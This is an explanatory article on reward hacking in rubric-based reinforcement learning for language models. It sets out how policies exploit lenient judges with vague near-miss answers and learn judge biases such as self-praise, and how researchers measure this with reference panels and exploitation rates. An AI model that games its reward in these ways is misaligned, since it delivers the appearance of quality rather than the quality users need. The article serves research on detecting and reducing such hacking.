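# Which part of the reward a policy exploits when one component writes the criteria and another applies them

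## What does it mean to split a reward into written criteria and a judge?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model, called the policy, by scoring its answers to prompts and adjusting it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score is the training reward. In mathematics or programming, a short program can often compute the reward by checking whether an answer matches the known result. Advice to a patient or an explanation of a chemical test can't be checked this way. For tasks like these, many developers now build the reward from two parts. A criteria writer (a person or a language model) lists what a good answer should contain and avoid. A judge, usually another language model, reads each answer and returns a verdict on every item in the list. A formula called the aggregation rule combines the verdicts into one number.

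A rubric is a weighted list of criteria for a single prompt, and a constitution is a set of principles that covers all prompts. Rubrics have already been used to train released models. Mistral AI's *Ministral 3* (2026) generated short rubrics for chat, instruction-following and open-ended reasoning prompts, had a language model check each answer against them, and used the fraction of satisfied items as the reward.

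The training reward is only a proxy for the quality that people want. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its reward while that quality stalls or falls. When the reward is split into written criteria and a judge, the policy may be exploiting the judge's mistakes or gaps in the criteria. The remedies differ, because a better judge does not add missing requirements. Most of the direct evidence on which of these happens dates from 2026 and comes from small and mid-sized open models that other models graded.

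### How a score changes the policy

Most of this work uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced for mathematics problems in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy samples a group of answers (64 in DeepSeek's own run). Each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

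$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The result is the answer's advantage. The update makes an answer's tokens (word fragments) more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Two mechanisms limit how much the policy changes. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio in one update, and a penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model.

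Only differences in reward within the group affect training. If every answer to a prompt earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no training signal, however good or bad the answers are. The division also removes the scale of the rewards, so a small gap in reward can change the policy as much as a large one.

### The older design: one learned score

Before rubrics, the usual reward for open-ended tasks was a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a model to predict which answer people prefer. Its criteria are implicit in its weights and in the preference labels used to train it. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) notes that the method typically takes tens of thousands of labels and that nobody can feasibly summarize their combined effect, so reading them helps little. *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, by the newsletter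 writer cameronrwolfe, points out that such a model can also learn to favor answers for their length or formatting.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy is heavily optimized against a learned score. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized policies against the smaller models while tracking the gold score, which rose, peaked and fell even as the score being optimized kept rising.

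The curves were regular enough to fit. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and beyond that point further optimization does harm. Larger reward models and more comparison data gave better gold scores. A larger policy did not over-optimize noticeably more than a smaller one, and a KL penalty worked much like stopping early.

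Those experiments are now dated, since the policies were GPT-3 models, and the "true" reward was itself a model's score. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites the same inverted U in later methods that use no separate reward model. That paper uses "over-optimization" only for the stretch where true reward strictly falls, which is narrower than reward hacking as defined above, since hacking includes a plateau. Gao and colleagues could see from their curves that the small model no longer tracked true reward well, but not whether it recognized some quality badly or gave that quality the wrong weight, because one network did both.

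### The rubric formula and a worked example

A written rubric separates those jobs. Let a rubric have criteria $c_1, \dots, c_K$ with weights $w_1, \dots, w_K$, positive for things the answer should do and negative for faults. The judge returns a verdict $g_k$ of 1 if criterion $k$ holds for the answer and 0 if it does not, so a 1 on a negative criterion means that the fault is present. In the version that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use, the reward is

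$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

It lies between 0 and 1. An answer gains by meeting the positive criteria and by avoiding the faults.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) uses the question of how to test for carbon dioxide in a reaction as an example prompt. Suppose the rubric has the four invented criteria below. The policy answers that one should bubble the gas through limewater, that the liquid turns milky as a white solid forms if carbon dioxide is present, and that no other gas does this.

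| Criterion | Weight | Correct verdict | Mistaken judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that limewater turns milky | +5 | met | met |
| Names the white solid as calcium carbonate | +3 | not met | met |
| Says to bubble the gas through the limewater | +2 | met | met |
| Tells the reader to identify the gas by smell | −4 | fault absent | fault absent |
| **Reward** | | **11/14** | **14/14** |

With correct verdicts, the answer earns 5 + 2 + 4 = 11 of 14 points. A careless judge might infer calcium carbonate from "white solid" and credit the second criterion too, raising the score to 14. The last claim in the answer is false, since sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky. No criterion covers this claim, so it changes neither score.

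Those are the two basic routes to unearned reward. The extra 3/14 comes from a judge error, a verdict that a more reliable reading of the same criterion would reverse. The free pass for the false claim comes from a criteria gap, an aspect of quality that the rubric omits or misstates, so that even a perfect judge cannot reward it correctly. If $Q$ is the quality people want, on the same scale, and $R_{\text{correct}}$ is what the rubric would pay under correct verdicts, then

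$$R - Q = (R - R_{\text{correct}}) + (R_{\text{correct}} - Q)$$

The left bracket is judge error. The right bracket combines the criteria gap with any fault in the aggregation rule, and it is much harder to measure because nobody has a formula for $Q$.

Under GRPO, a single wrong verdict strongly pushes the policy towards whatever wording misled the judge. Suppose none of the four answers in a group names calcium carbonate, and the judge correctly gives three of them 11/14 but mistakenly gives the fourth 14/14. The fourth answer's advantage is about +1.7, and each of the others' is about −0.6. The advantages would be the same if the disputed criterion had a weight of 1 instead of 3, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between the scores.

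Judges more often credit a response that fails a criterion than reject one that meets it. Mahmoud and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and popular judge, with a panel of stronger models. On medical rubrics, it credited something the panel rejected in 10.3% of its verdicts and rejected something the panel credited in 6.8%. On science rubrics, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, also concludes that rubric judges err mostly by accepting what they should reject.

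A criteria gap works more quietly. If some answers in a group contain the false claim about limewater and others do not, the claim itself makes no difference to their rewards, so training applies no pressure against it. It can still spread if it tends to come along with things the rubric does pay for. Rezaei and colleagues put a ceiling on the distortion. They treat true quality as a weighted sum over listed and unlisted criteria, with $w_I$ for the weights of the unlisted ones, and compare the update under true quality, $g_U$, with the update under the rubric, $g_R$:

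$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

The square root measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters, and $\lVert w_I \rVert_1$ is the total weight of the omitted criteria. If that weight is small, the rubric can mislead the policy only slightly. The proof takes the judge's verdicts on the listed criteria as given and covers only omissions. Misstated criteria are a separate danger. The same paper gives "This reaction is specific to CO2" as an example of a desirable statement that the rubric fails to reward, but the statement is chemically wrong. If a criterion were written from that example, a judge that applied it accurately would reward the error.

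Papers normalize the sum differently. Rezaei and colleagues subtract points for faults and divide by the positive weights alone, which gives the limewater answer 7/10. The choice hardly matters under GRPO, because for a given prompt each score is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other, and group normalization removes both differences.

### From shared principles to a rubric for every prompt

Constitutional AI introduced written criteria to this kind of training in 2022. Bai and colleagues wrote around ten principles, had a language model choose the better of two answers according to a principle, and trained a preference model on those choices. The policy still trained against a learned score, so the written principles affected its reward only indirectly. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe constitutions and rubrics as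 the same object at different levels of detail: a constitution sets out what matters before anyone has seen the prompt, while a rubric does so for a specific prompt.

Two papers from July 2025 turned per-prompt rubrics into a working method. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the science ones. Both models saw a reference answer and were prompted to write 7 to 20 items per rubric. One medical prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. Its rubric gives weight 5 to recommending about 150 mEq over the first four hours and weight 4 to explaining why only a partial correction is safe. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, sampled 16 answers per prompt, GPT-4o-mini judged them, and GRPO used the resulting rewards to update the policy. The paper tests both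 a weighted sum of the item scores and a single overall rating that the judge gives after reading the whole rubric.

The overall rating did best. It beat a judge that scored answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA-Diamond gain is safer to rely on because its answers are either right or wrong, whereas GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded HealthBench, so any habit that exploited its grading errors would raise both the reward and the HealthBench score. The source of the criteria also mattered. In a separate run on HealthBench prompts, policies scored 35.9% with rubrics generated from reference answers, 34.8% with human-written rubrics and 32.0% with rubrics generated without references.

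The other paper, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), applied the idea to following instructions. Small models answered 130,000 user instructions. For each instruction, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct listed the ways such answers could fail and rated the importance of each item from 0 to 100. The same model then judged two answers per instruction from the policy, scoring each answer 25 times on every item, and the team averaged the scores. For items that code can check, such as a required keyword, they averaged in the result of a small program. The policy learned from the higher- and lower-scoring answers through direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the preferred answer in a fixed set of pairs. The trained policy improved on all five benchmarks.

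Even so, the policy hacked the reward in the first experiments, sometimes producing an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The team responded by changing the criteria, adding to every checklist a maximum-weight (100) requirement that the response address the request directly and without off-topic material.

### Who writes, who judges and what stays fixed

Later designs differ mainly in which parts may change. A component is frozen if nobody updates it while another is training, but a frozen writer can still produce new criteria. Rezaei and colleagues start from human-written rubrics. At each training step, they prompt o3-mini to compare answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier one and turn the differences into extra criteria, so the rubric grows even though only the policy's weights change. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the writer together with the policy.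 *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a writer and a judge in turns, freezing each while the other learns from preference data (pairs of answers with a label for the better one). The trained writer and judge are then used to reward a policy.

| Design | Who writes | Who judges | Frozen while the policy trains | Example |
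|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | People, for all prompts | A model compares answers; a preference model trained on its choices gives the reward | Principles and preference model | Bai and colleagues |
| Human-written rubrics | Annotators or experts, for each prompt | A prompted model | Rubrics and judge | The baseline in Rezaei and colleagues |
| Rubrics generated once | A prompted model | A prompted model, sometimes with programs | Rubrics and judge | Gunjal and colleagues; Viswanathan and colleagues |
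| Rubrics revised during training | A prompted model, or a writer that trains with the policy | A separate model | The judge, and the writer if it is only prompted | Rezaei and colleagues; *EvoRubrics* |
| Trained writer-judge pair | A model trained on preference data | A model trained on the same data | Both, once their own training has ended | Xu and colleagues |

Actual systems mix these rows. *AdvancedIF* (2025), a project on instruction following, fine-tuned one model on thousands of expert-written rubrics so that it could write new ones, and separately trained a judge to agree with expert raters.

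## How can one tell which part a policy is exploiting?

In the limewater example, a reader who knows some chemistry can see that a careless verdict added three points and that the rubric missed a false claim. A training run produces far too many answers to check this way. The excess reward, $R - Q$, is the sum of judge error ($R - R_{\text{correct}}$) and the criteria gap ($R_{\text{correct}} - Q$, which also includes any fault in the aggregation rule). Nobody can measure either part directly, so we can't simply compare their values before and after training to see which one grew.

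Measuring judge error requires an ideal judge. Researchers approximate it with one or more stronger models, called reference judges, and use their score, $R_{\text{ref}}$, in place of $R_{\text{correct}}$. Any mistake that the training judge and the reference judges share then cancels out of $R - R_{\text{ref}}$ and appears in $R_{\text{ref}} - Q$, where it looks like a fault in the criteria.

For the criteria gap, researchers can collect preferences by having a person or a model pick the better of two answers or rate each from 1 to 7. Suppose the reward rises from 0.3 to 0.4 during training while readers prefer the untrained policy's answer in 70% of pairs. The reward has clearly risen without the answers getting better, but the 70% is not an amount of reward, so one can't subtract it from 0.4. The split therefore helps researchers sort evidence, but they can't use it to calculate that,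 say, two-thirds of the excess reward came from the judge's errors.

### Several graders, one set of answers

Mahmoud and colleagues built tools for detecting both judge errors and gaps in the criteria. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, with machine-generated rubrics from the RubricHub collection. For each domain, they did one run with a weak training judge and one with a strong judge, using the same training settings in all four runs. They also repeated the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

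The judges were chosen by having candidate models grade answers to 1,000 prompts per domain and comparing their verdicts with the majority vote of three reference judges: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both domains but costs much more to run, which is partly why weak judges remain common.

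The reference judges graded saved versions of the policy (checkpoints) on 300 test prompts per domain, but never supplied reward for training. They used the same instructions, rubrics and formula as the training judge. Only the grading model differed, so any gap between the two rewards had to come from different verdicts.

A gap between two judges' scores proves little by itself, because one judge may just be more lenient. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore don't interpret the size of the gap, but look at whether each judge's scores rise or fall during training. A judge that is always ten points too generous raises its own curve by ten points at every checkpoint, so it can't make one curve rise while the other falls. In their medical run with an 8-billion-parameter policy, the stronger judge's score peaked around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's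 score kept climbing. This rules out only a constant bias. The curves can also diverge without any hacking if the policy drifts towards a style that the stronger judge scores too harshly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also examined the disputed criteria and the policy's outputs.

### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues go down to single criteria. They compare each checkpoint with the one 25 training steps earlier and ask what share of the newly won credit the whole panel rejects. Number the criteria of all the test prompts in one long list, and let criterion $k$ have weight $w_k$ (all weights are positive in these datasets). Let $n_k$ be 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. Let $u_k$ be 1 if all three reference judges reject it now, and 0 otherwise. The exploitation rate at this checkpoint is

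$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k n_k u_k}{\sum_k w_k n_k}$$

Here is an invented case with one prompt and four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, previous checkpoint | Training judge, now | Reference judges, now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that limewater turns milky | 5 | not met | met | all credit it |
| Names the white solid as calcium carbonate | 3 | not met | met | all reject it |
| Says that excess gas clears the liquid again | 2 | not met | met | two reject it, one credits it |
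| Says to bubble the gas through the limewater | 2 | met | met | all credit it |

The weights of the newly credited criteria add up to 5 + 3 + 2 = 10. The panel unanimously rejects only the criterion about calcium carbonate, so the rate is 3/10, or 30%. Under a majority vote, it would be 50%. The last criterion doesn't count because the policy had already earned it.

In the medical run with the weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65%. The level alone is weak evidence of exploitation, because a noisy judge can produce a similar figure even when the policy has stopped changing. Suppose half of the criteria hold for such a policy's answers, half do not, and all have equal weight. At each checkpoint, the judge credits a criterion that holds with probability 0.95 and one that fails with probability 0.10. The probability that a criterion is newly credited, meaning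 not credited at one checkpoint but credited at the next, is then 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 if it holds and 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 if it fails. About 65% of the new credits are therefore wrong.

Even a rising rate can occur without exploitation, because real improvements become rarer late in training and random flips make up more of what is new. But flips that go both ways at a steady rate don't raise an average, so they don't explain why the training reward rose sharply under the weak judge while the panel's reward levelled off.

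Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the rates count only unanimous rejections. This holds if those rejections are right. The team compared the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per domain, using macro-F1, which averages how well a grader recovers the experts' passes and fails. The panel members scored between 79 and 82 out of 100. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, and GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 in both.

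The panel matches the experts' labels modestly better than the weak judge does, but the labels don't show that its members are more accurate than the strong judge. When the panel rejects something that GPT-OSS-120B credited, either may be right. The labels also came from different rubrics and from answers by older GPT-4 models, so they measure the panel's general competence, not its accuracy on these runs.

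### Judging without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues use rubric-free judging to find what the criteria leave out, since better verdicts on the same criteria can't reveal it. The three reference judges receive a question with one answer from the untrained policy and one from the trained policy, but no rubric. They rate both answers from 1 to 7 on completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety, and then give each an overall score. They see every pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the answer shown first.

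If the same models prefer the trained policy when they apply the rubric and the untrained policy when they judge without it, a weak training judge can't be the explanation. The rubric, or the way its verdicts are combined, rewards something that doesn't lead the models to prefer the answer as a whole. This disagreement occurred on most medical prompts, even in the run with the strong judge.

Rubric-free judging still depends on instructions, however. In this study, the judge's instructions are to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This standard is sensible, but it is itself a short rubric, and it counts directly against the long, claim-filled answers that the trained policies tended to write.

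The result also depends on which model judges. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which studies the aggregation rule, two models compared, without a rubric, the same science answers from untrained and trained policies. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained policy in 1% of the pairs it decided, and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%. In medicine, both preferred the untrained policy, in 66% and 94% of decided pairs respectively. A preference from one rubric-free judge is therefore weak evidence of a criteria gap. Agreement among judges from different developers is better evidence, and in the medical run with the strong judge, all three of Mahmoud and colleagues' judges favored the same policy.

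A related test is to grade responses with criteria that training never used. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does this with criteria written by physicians. This test gives a score instead of a preference, and one can track the score during training. But the new criteria have gaps too, and the difference between scores on the two rubrics is still not $R_{\text{correct}} - Q$.

### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

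All of these measurements need expensive judges at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge. It measures how differently the policy would write if it could read the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the policy receives 300 test prompts with the rubric in its instructions and writes $K = 10$ answers to each. The same policy then computes how likely it finds each answer $o_{i,j}$, once with the rubric in view and once with the prompt alone. Write $\ell^{\text{cond}}$ and $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ for the average log-probability per token in the two cases, and $|D|$ for the number of prompts. The gap is

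$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{|D|\,K} \sum_{i,j} \left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o_{i,j}^{(t)}) - \ell^{\text{cond}}(o_{i,j}^{(t)})\right]$$

If the average log-probabilities per token are −0.8 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.2, so a typical token is $e^{-0.2} \approx 0.82$ times as likely without the rubric. The gap is normally negative because it estimates the negative of a per-token KL divergence between the policy's answers with and without the rubric. A gap near zero means that the policy writes much the same way whether or not it sees the rubric.

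Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the reference judges' reward at 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that both rise for much of a run will correlate anyway, so the timing of the peaks is stronger evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the reference judges' reward. The training judge's reward always peaked at or near the last checkpoint, so it gave no signal to stop training early under the weak judge.

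Stopping at the gap's peak had a small practical benefit in the weak-judge medical runs, which covered all three policy sizes. It lost at most 0.13% in reference reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training reward's peak.

The team also tested two less interesting explanations. Longer answers might close the gap by themselves, but the gap stopped closing under the weak judge, where medical answers grew more (4.1-fold, compared with 2.8-fold under the strong judge). The answers written with the rubric in view did not get worse either. The panel's reward for them stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in the weak-judge medical run.

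A developer can use the gap to decide when to stop, but not to identify which verdict or criterion is at fault. Because the gap takes the rubric as the standard, a policy that has fully internalized a rubric with a serious omission would also look perfect. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end even though rubric-free judges preferred the untrained policy.

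### Changing one part and holding the rest fixed

Comparing graders shows where the policy gets score it didn't earn, either from verdicts the panel rejects or on answers that lose when judged without the rubric. It can't show what the policy would have learned with a different judge or different criteria. That requires changing one part, keeping everything else the same, and training again.

Mahmoud and colleagues did this for the judge. Within each domain, the weak-judge and strong-judge runs differ only in the training judge, so the lower exploitation rate under GPT-OSS-120B is good evidence that a better judge reduces exploitation. Their claim about the rubric has weaker support because they never trained on an altered rubric. They describe that part of their analysis as correlational and name reweighted criteria and added penalties as next steps.

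*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* starts from the same reversal, in which rubric scores rise while rubric-free judges prefer the untrained model, but disputes the explanation for it. Its experiments kept the medical criteria word for word and changed only the aggregation rule, so that criteria in a group earned credit only when met together. On the physicians' criteria, the untrained policy scored 54.1, the policy trained on the usual weighted sum scored 26.0, and the one trained on grouped criteria scored 34.9. The paper concludes that the medical criteria are "not to blame".

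That goes too far. The new rule recovered about a third of the loss, and adding a criterion against burying urgent advice might have helped too. An intervention that shows one part makes a difference doesn't rule out effects from the other parts.

Changing the judge doesn't always matter. *QUBRIC* (2026) reports an experiment in which the same starting policy was trained on the same prompts and rubrics with three different judges: a 32-billion-parameter model, a 235-billion-parameter model and a leading proprietary one. The resulting policies were comparable in quality. This result is compatible with the large difference that Mahmoud and colleagues found if judge errors do harm mainly when accuracy is below some level, but neither paper identifies that level.

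Other interventions involve no training. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) graded security reports with flaws they had planted, so they knew the right verdict in advance. Changing the rubric's criteria raised the share of correct reports that passed from 2% to 100%, while changing the judge usually moved it by a few points. Nearly all the criteria that failed correct reports were for something outside the task, such as advice on how to fix the problem.

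Similarly, *RubricBench* (2026) found that replacing machine-generated rubrics with human-written ones, while keeping the judge fixed, raised accuracy by 27 points. Both results show that the criteria can decide a grade, but neither shows which part a policy would exploit, because no policy was learning from those grades.

Researchers can also plant the fault themselves. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ordinary runs are too confounded to explain: true quality is invisible, judges have many biases at once, and nobody knows when the hacking began. They therefore added a known bias to an ordinary judge's score,

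$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main experiments. Logging the two terms separately shows when the policy starts to collect the bonus. A 4-billion-parameter policy did so in six of eight combinations of bias and dataset.

Here the cause of the extra reward is certain, but the design can't show how often policies exploit an ordinary judge's natural errors. The "unbiased" score also still comes from a model with its own biases.

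Any of these designs fails if two things change at once. *Autorubric* (2026) checked a trained policy with a second judge, and the policy's advantage over the untrained model shrank from 0.039 to 0.023. But the second judge scored newly generated answers, so, as the paper says, the comparison can't isolate the judge's influence.

### Shared blind spots and single runs

A panel of three models from three companies sounds like three opinions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how independent such opinions are, using nine models from seven families on questions that 100 people had each labeled. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation $\bar\phi$, the number of effectively independent votes is

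$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

On the main dataset, the average correlation between judges, $\bar\phi$, was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Three judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes. The judges were deciding whether one sentence follows from another, so the exact figures may not carry over to rubrics.

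Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave judges from several vendors the same criteria and compared their ratings with human ratings. On all seven test sets with graded scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with the people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how shared errors inflate scores, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

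Mahmoud and colleagues probably understate judge error, because both training judges and one of the three reference judges come from OpenAI. If GPT-5.4 repeats a mistake of GPT-4o-mini, the panel's rejection is no longer unanimous and the exploitation rate misses the case. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports exploitation rates from 33% to 76% on identical answers when only the final check changes. Collecting more human labels on answers from the trained policies would do more to settle how large the judge error is than adding a fourth or fifth model to the panel.

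Some results could also be due to chance, because Mahmoud and colleagues were limited to one training run per configuration. Their confidence intervals account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs, which can be large. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the gap between two training methods on GPQA-Diamond was −3.5, −5.6 and +6.6 points in three pairs of runs that differed only in their random seed. The finding that policies exploit GPT-4o-mini is fairly safe, since it appeared in both domains and at all three policy sizes. The exact step at which a curve peaks, or a small difference between two strong-judge runs, could easily change with another seed.

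## How does a policy exploit the judge?

By the end of training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, most of the new credit that policies gained was for criteria they had not met, according to a unanimous panel of three stronger models. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this share every 25 steps. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it was much lower and did not grow.

| Domain | Training judge | Share of new credits that the panel rejected |
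|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Training with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, improved the policy at first. In the medical run, the panel's reward for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 over the first 250 steps. By step 450 it had fallen to 0.36, while GPT-4o-mini's reward was still rising.

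The same rise and fall appears on HealthBench, whose physician-written criteria were not used in training. GPT-4.1 graded each policy's answers to 1,000 of the benchmark's conversations. The untrained policy scored 21.4%. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% at step 350 and ended at 31.6%. Under the weak judge, the policy lost about a fifth of its gain (the paper reports a quarter, but its scores give 19%). The drop is small and comes from a single run, but it agrees with the panel. At step 200 the strong judge's policy was only one point ahead, at 30.3%, so most of the benefit of the better judge came from being able to train for longer.

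A more capable policy does not avoid the problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of rejected credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, although the larger policies earned more reward from the panel.

Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a stronger judge reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it. Their claim that some exploitation remains is uncertain, because a steady rate of 15–21% could also come from ordinary grading noise.

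### Near misses that earn full credit

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the training judge's and the panel's explanations and wrote a sentence on why the judge had erred. A smaller model then sorted the cases into three types. In each of the invented examples below, the judge marks the criterion as met.

| Type of error | Share | Criterion | What the answer says |
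|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36.0% | Says to take the tablets with food and to avoid alcohol | "Take the tablets with food." |
| Implied content read as stated | 34.6% | Tells the patient not to drive | "These tablets can make you very drowsy." |
| Loose matching | 29.4% | States that antibiotics do not work against viruses | "Antibiotics are not always the best choice for a cold." |

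The largest group, 32.9% of all cases, is answers that meet one required condition and miss another. A further 16.6%, classified in the taxonomy as implied content, make the main claim but omit the reason or qualification that the criterion also requires. Together, just under half of the wrong credits went to answers that met only part of a criterion.

This happened even though the judge's instructions were to credit a multi-part criterion only if the answer met every part. Splitting "with food and no alcohol" into two criteria would probably prevent some of these errors without changing the judge. A wrong verdict counts as judge error, but the wording of the criterion can make it more or less likely.

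Near misses spread because of how GRPO updates the policy. Suppose one answer in a group states that antibiotics do not work against viruses, and another says only that they are not always the best choice. A strict judge gives the first answer more reward, so the policy learns to be exact, but a loose judge gives both the same reward, and training no longer favors the exact statement. Vague remarks are easier to produce, and a long answer has room for many of them.

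The mix of error types barely changed during training and barely differed between the two domains or the two judges. However, GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B. On answers from the untrained policy, it wrongly credited only about two to four times as many criteria. Training therefore seems to have widened the difference between the judges, although the two counts define an error slightly differently.

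Mahmoud and colleagues take the stable mix as a sign of general limits in checking answers against rubrics, rather than quirks of one model. They may be right, but both judges are OpenAI models, and a similar mix is not very surprising with only three broad types. GPT-5.4, which diagnosed the errors, was also on the panel whose rejections defined them.

### Biases that appear in no criterion

In all of those cases, the judge applied a stated criterion too leniently. A judge may also favor features that no criterion mentions, such as confident self-praise. Wang and colleagues built this second kind of error into their experimental set-up, CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), by adding 0.5 to an ordinary judge's rubric score whenever an answer had a chosen feature. The rubric does not mention the feature, so someone who read only the criteria could not have predicted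 what the policy would learn.

The team tried four features: particular words, a warm closing phrase, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed three-part format. They tested each on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges. Hacking occurred in six of the eight settings. The team counted hacking as starting at the step where the average bonus had passed a threshold and the feature had also become common among the highest-scoring answers.

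| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| HealthBench | Fixed format | no hacking | – |
| VerInstruct | Warm closing | no hacking | – |

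The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps, before any hacking. An answer counts as good if the ordinary judge scores it above 0.5, and as poor otherwise. The ratio is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer has it. If 20% of good answers and 10% of poor ones closed warmly, the ratio would be (0.20/0.80) / (0.10/0.90) = 2.25.

The policy tended to exploit a feature early in training if the feature appeared about as often in good answers as in poor ones, and late if it appeared mainly in poor ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that when training on the ordinary score reinforces good answers, it also reinforces the first kind of feature. Self-praise appeared mainly in poor answers at first, so the ordinary score counteracted the bonus.

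Six runs are not much evidence for such a rule, and the team's reruns of two settings, with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, weaken it. The figures do not support the team's claim that the link holds at every bonus size. At both sizes, the policy began to exploit the words on HealthBench much earlier than the format on VerInstruct (step 133 versus 316 with the 0.3 bonus, and 70 versus 262 with the 1.0 bonus), even though the words had the *lower* odds ratio.

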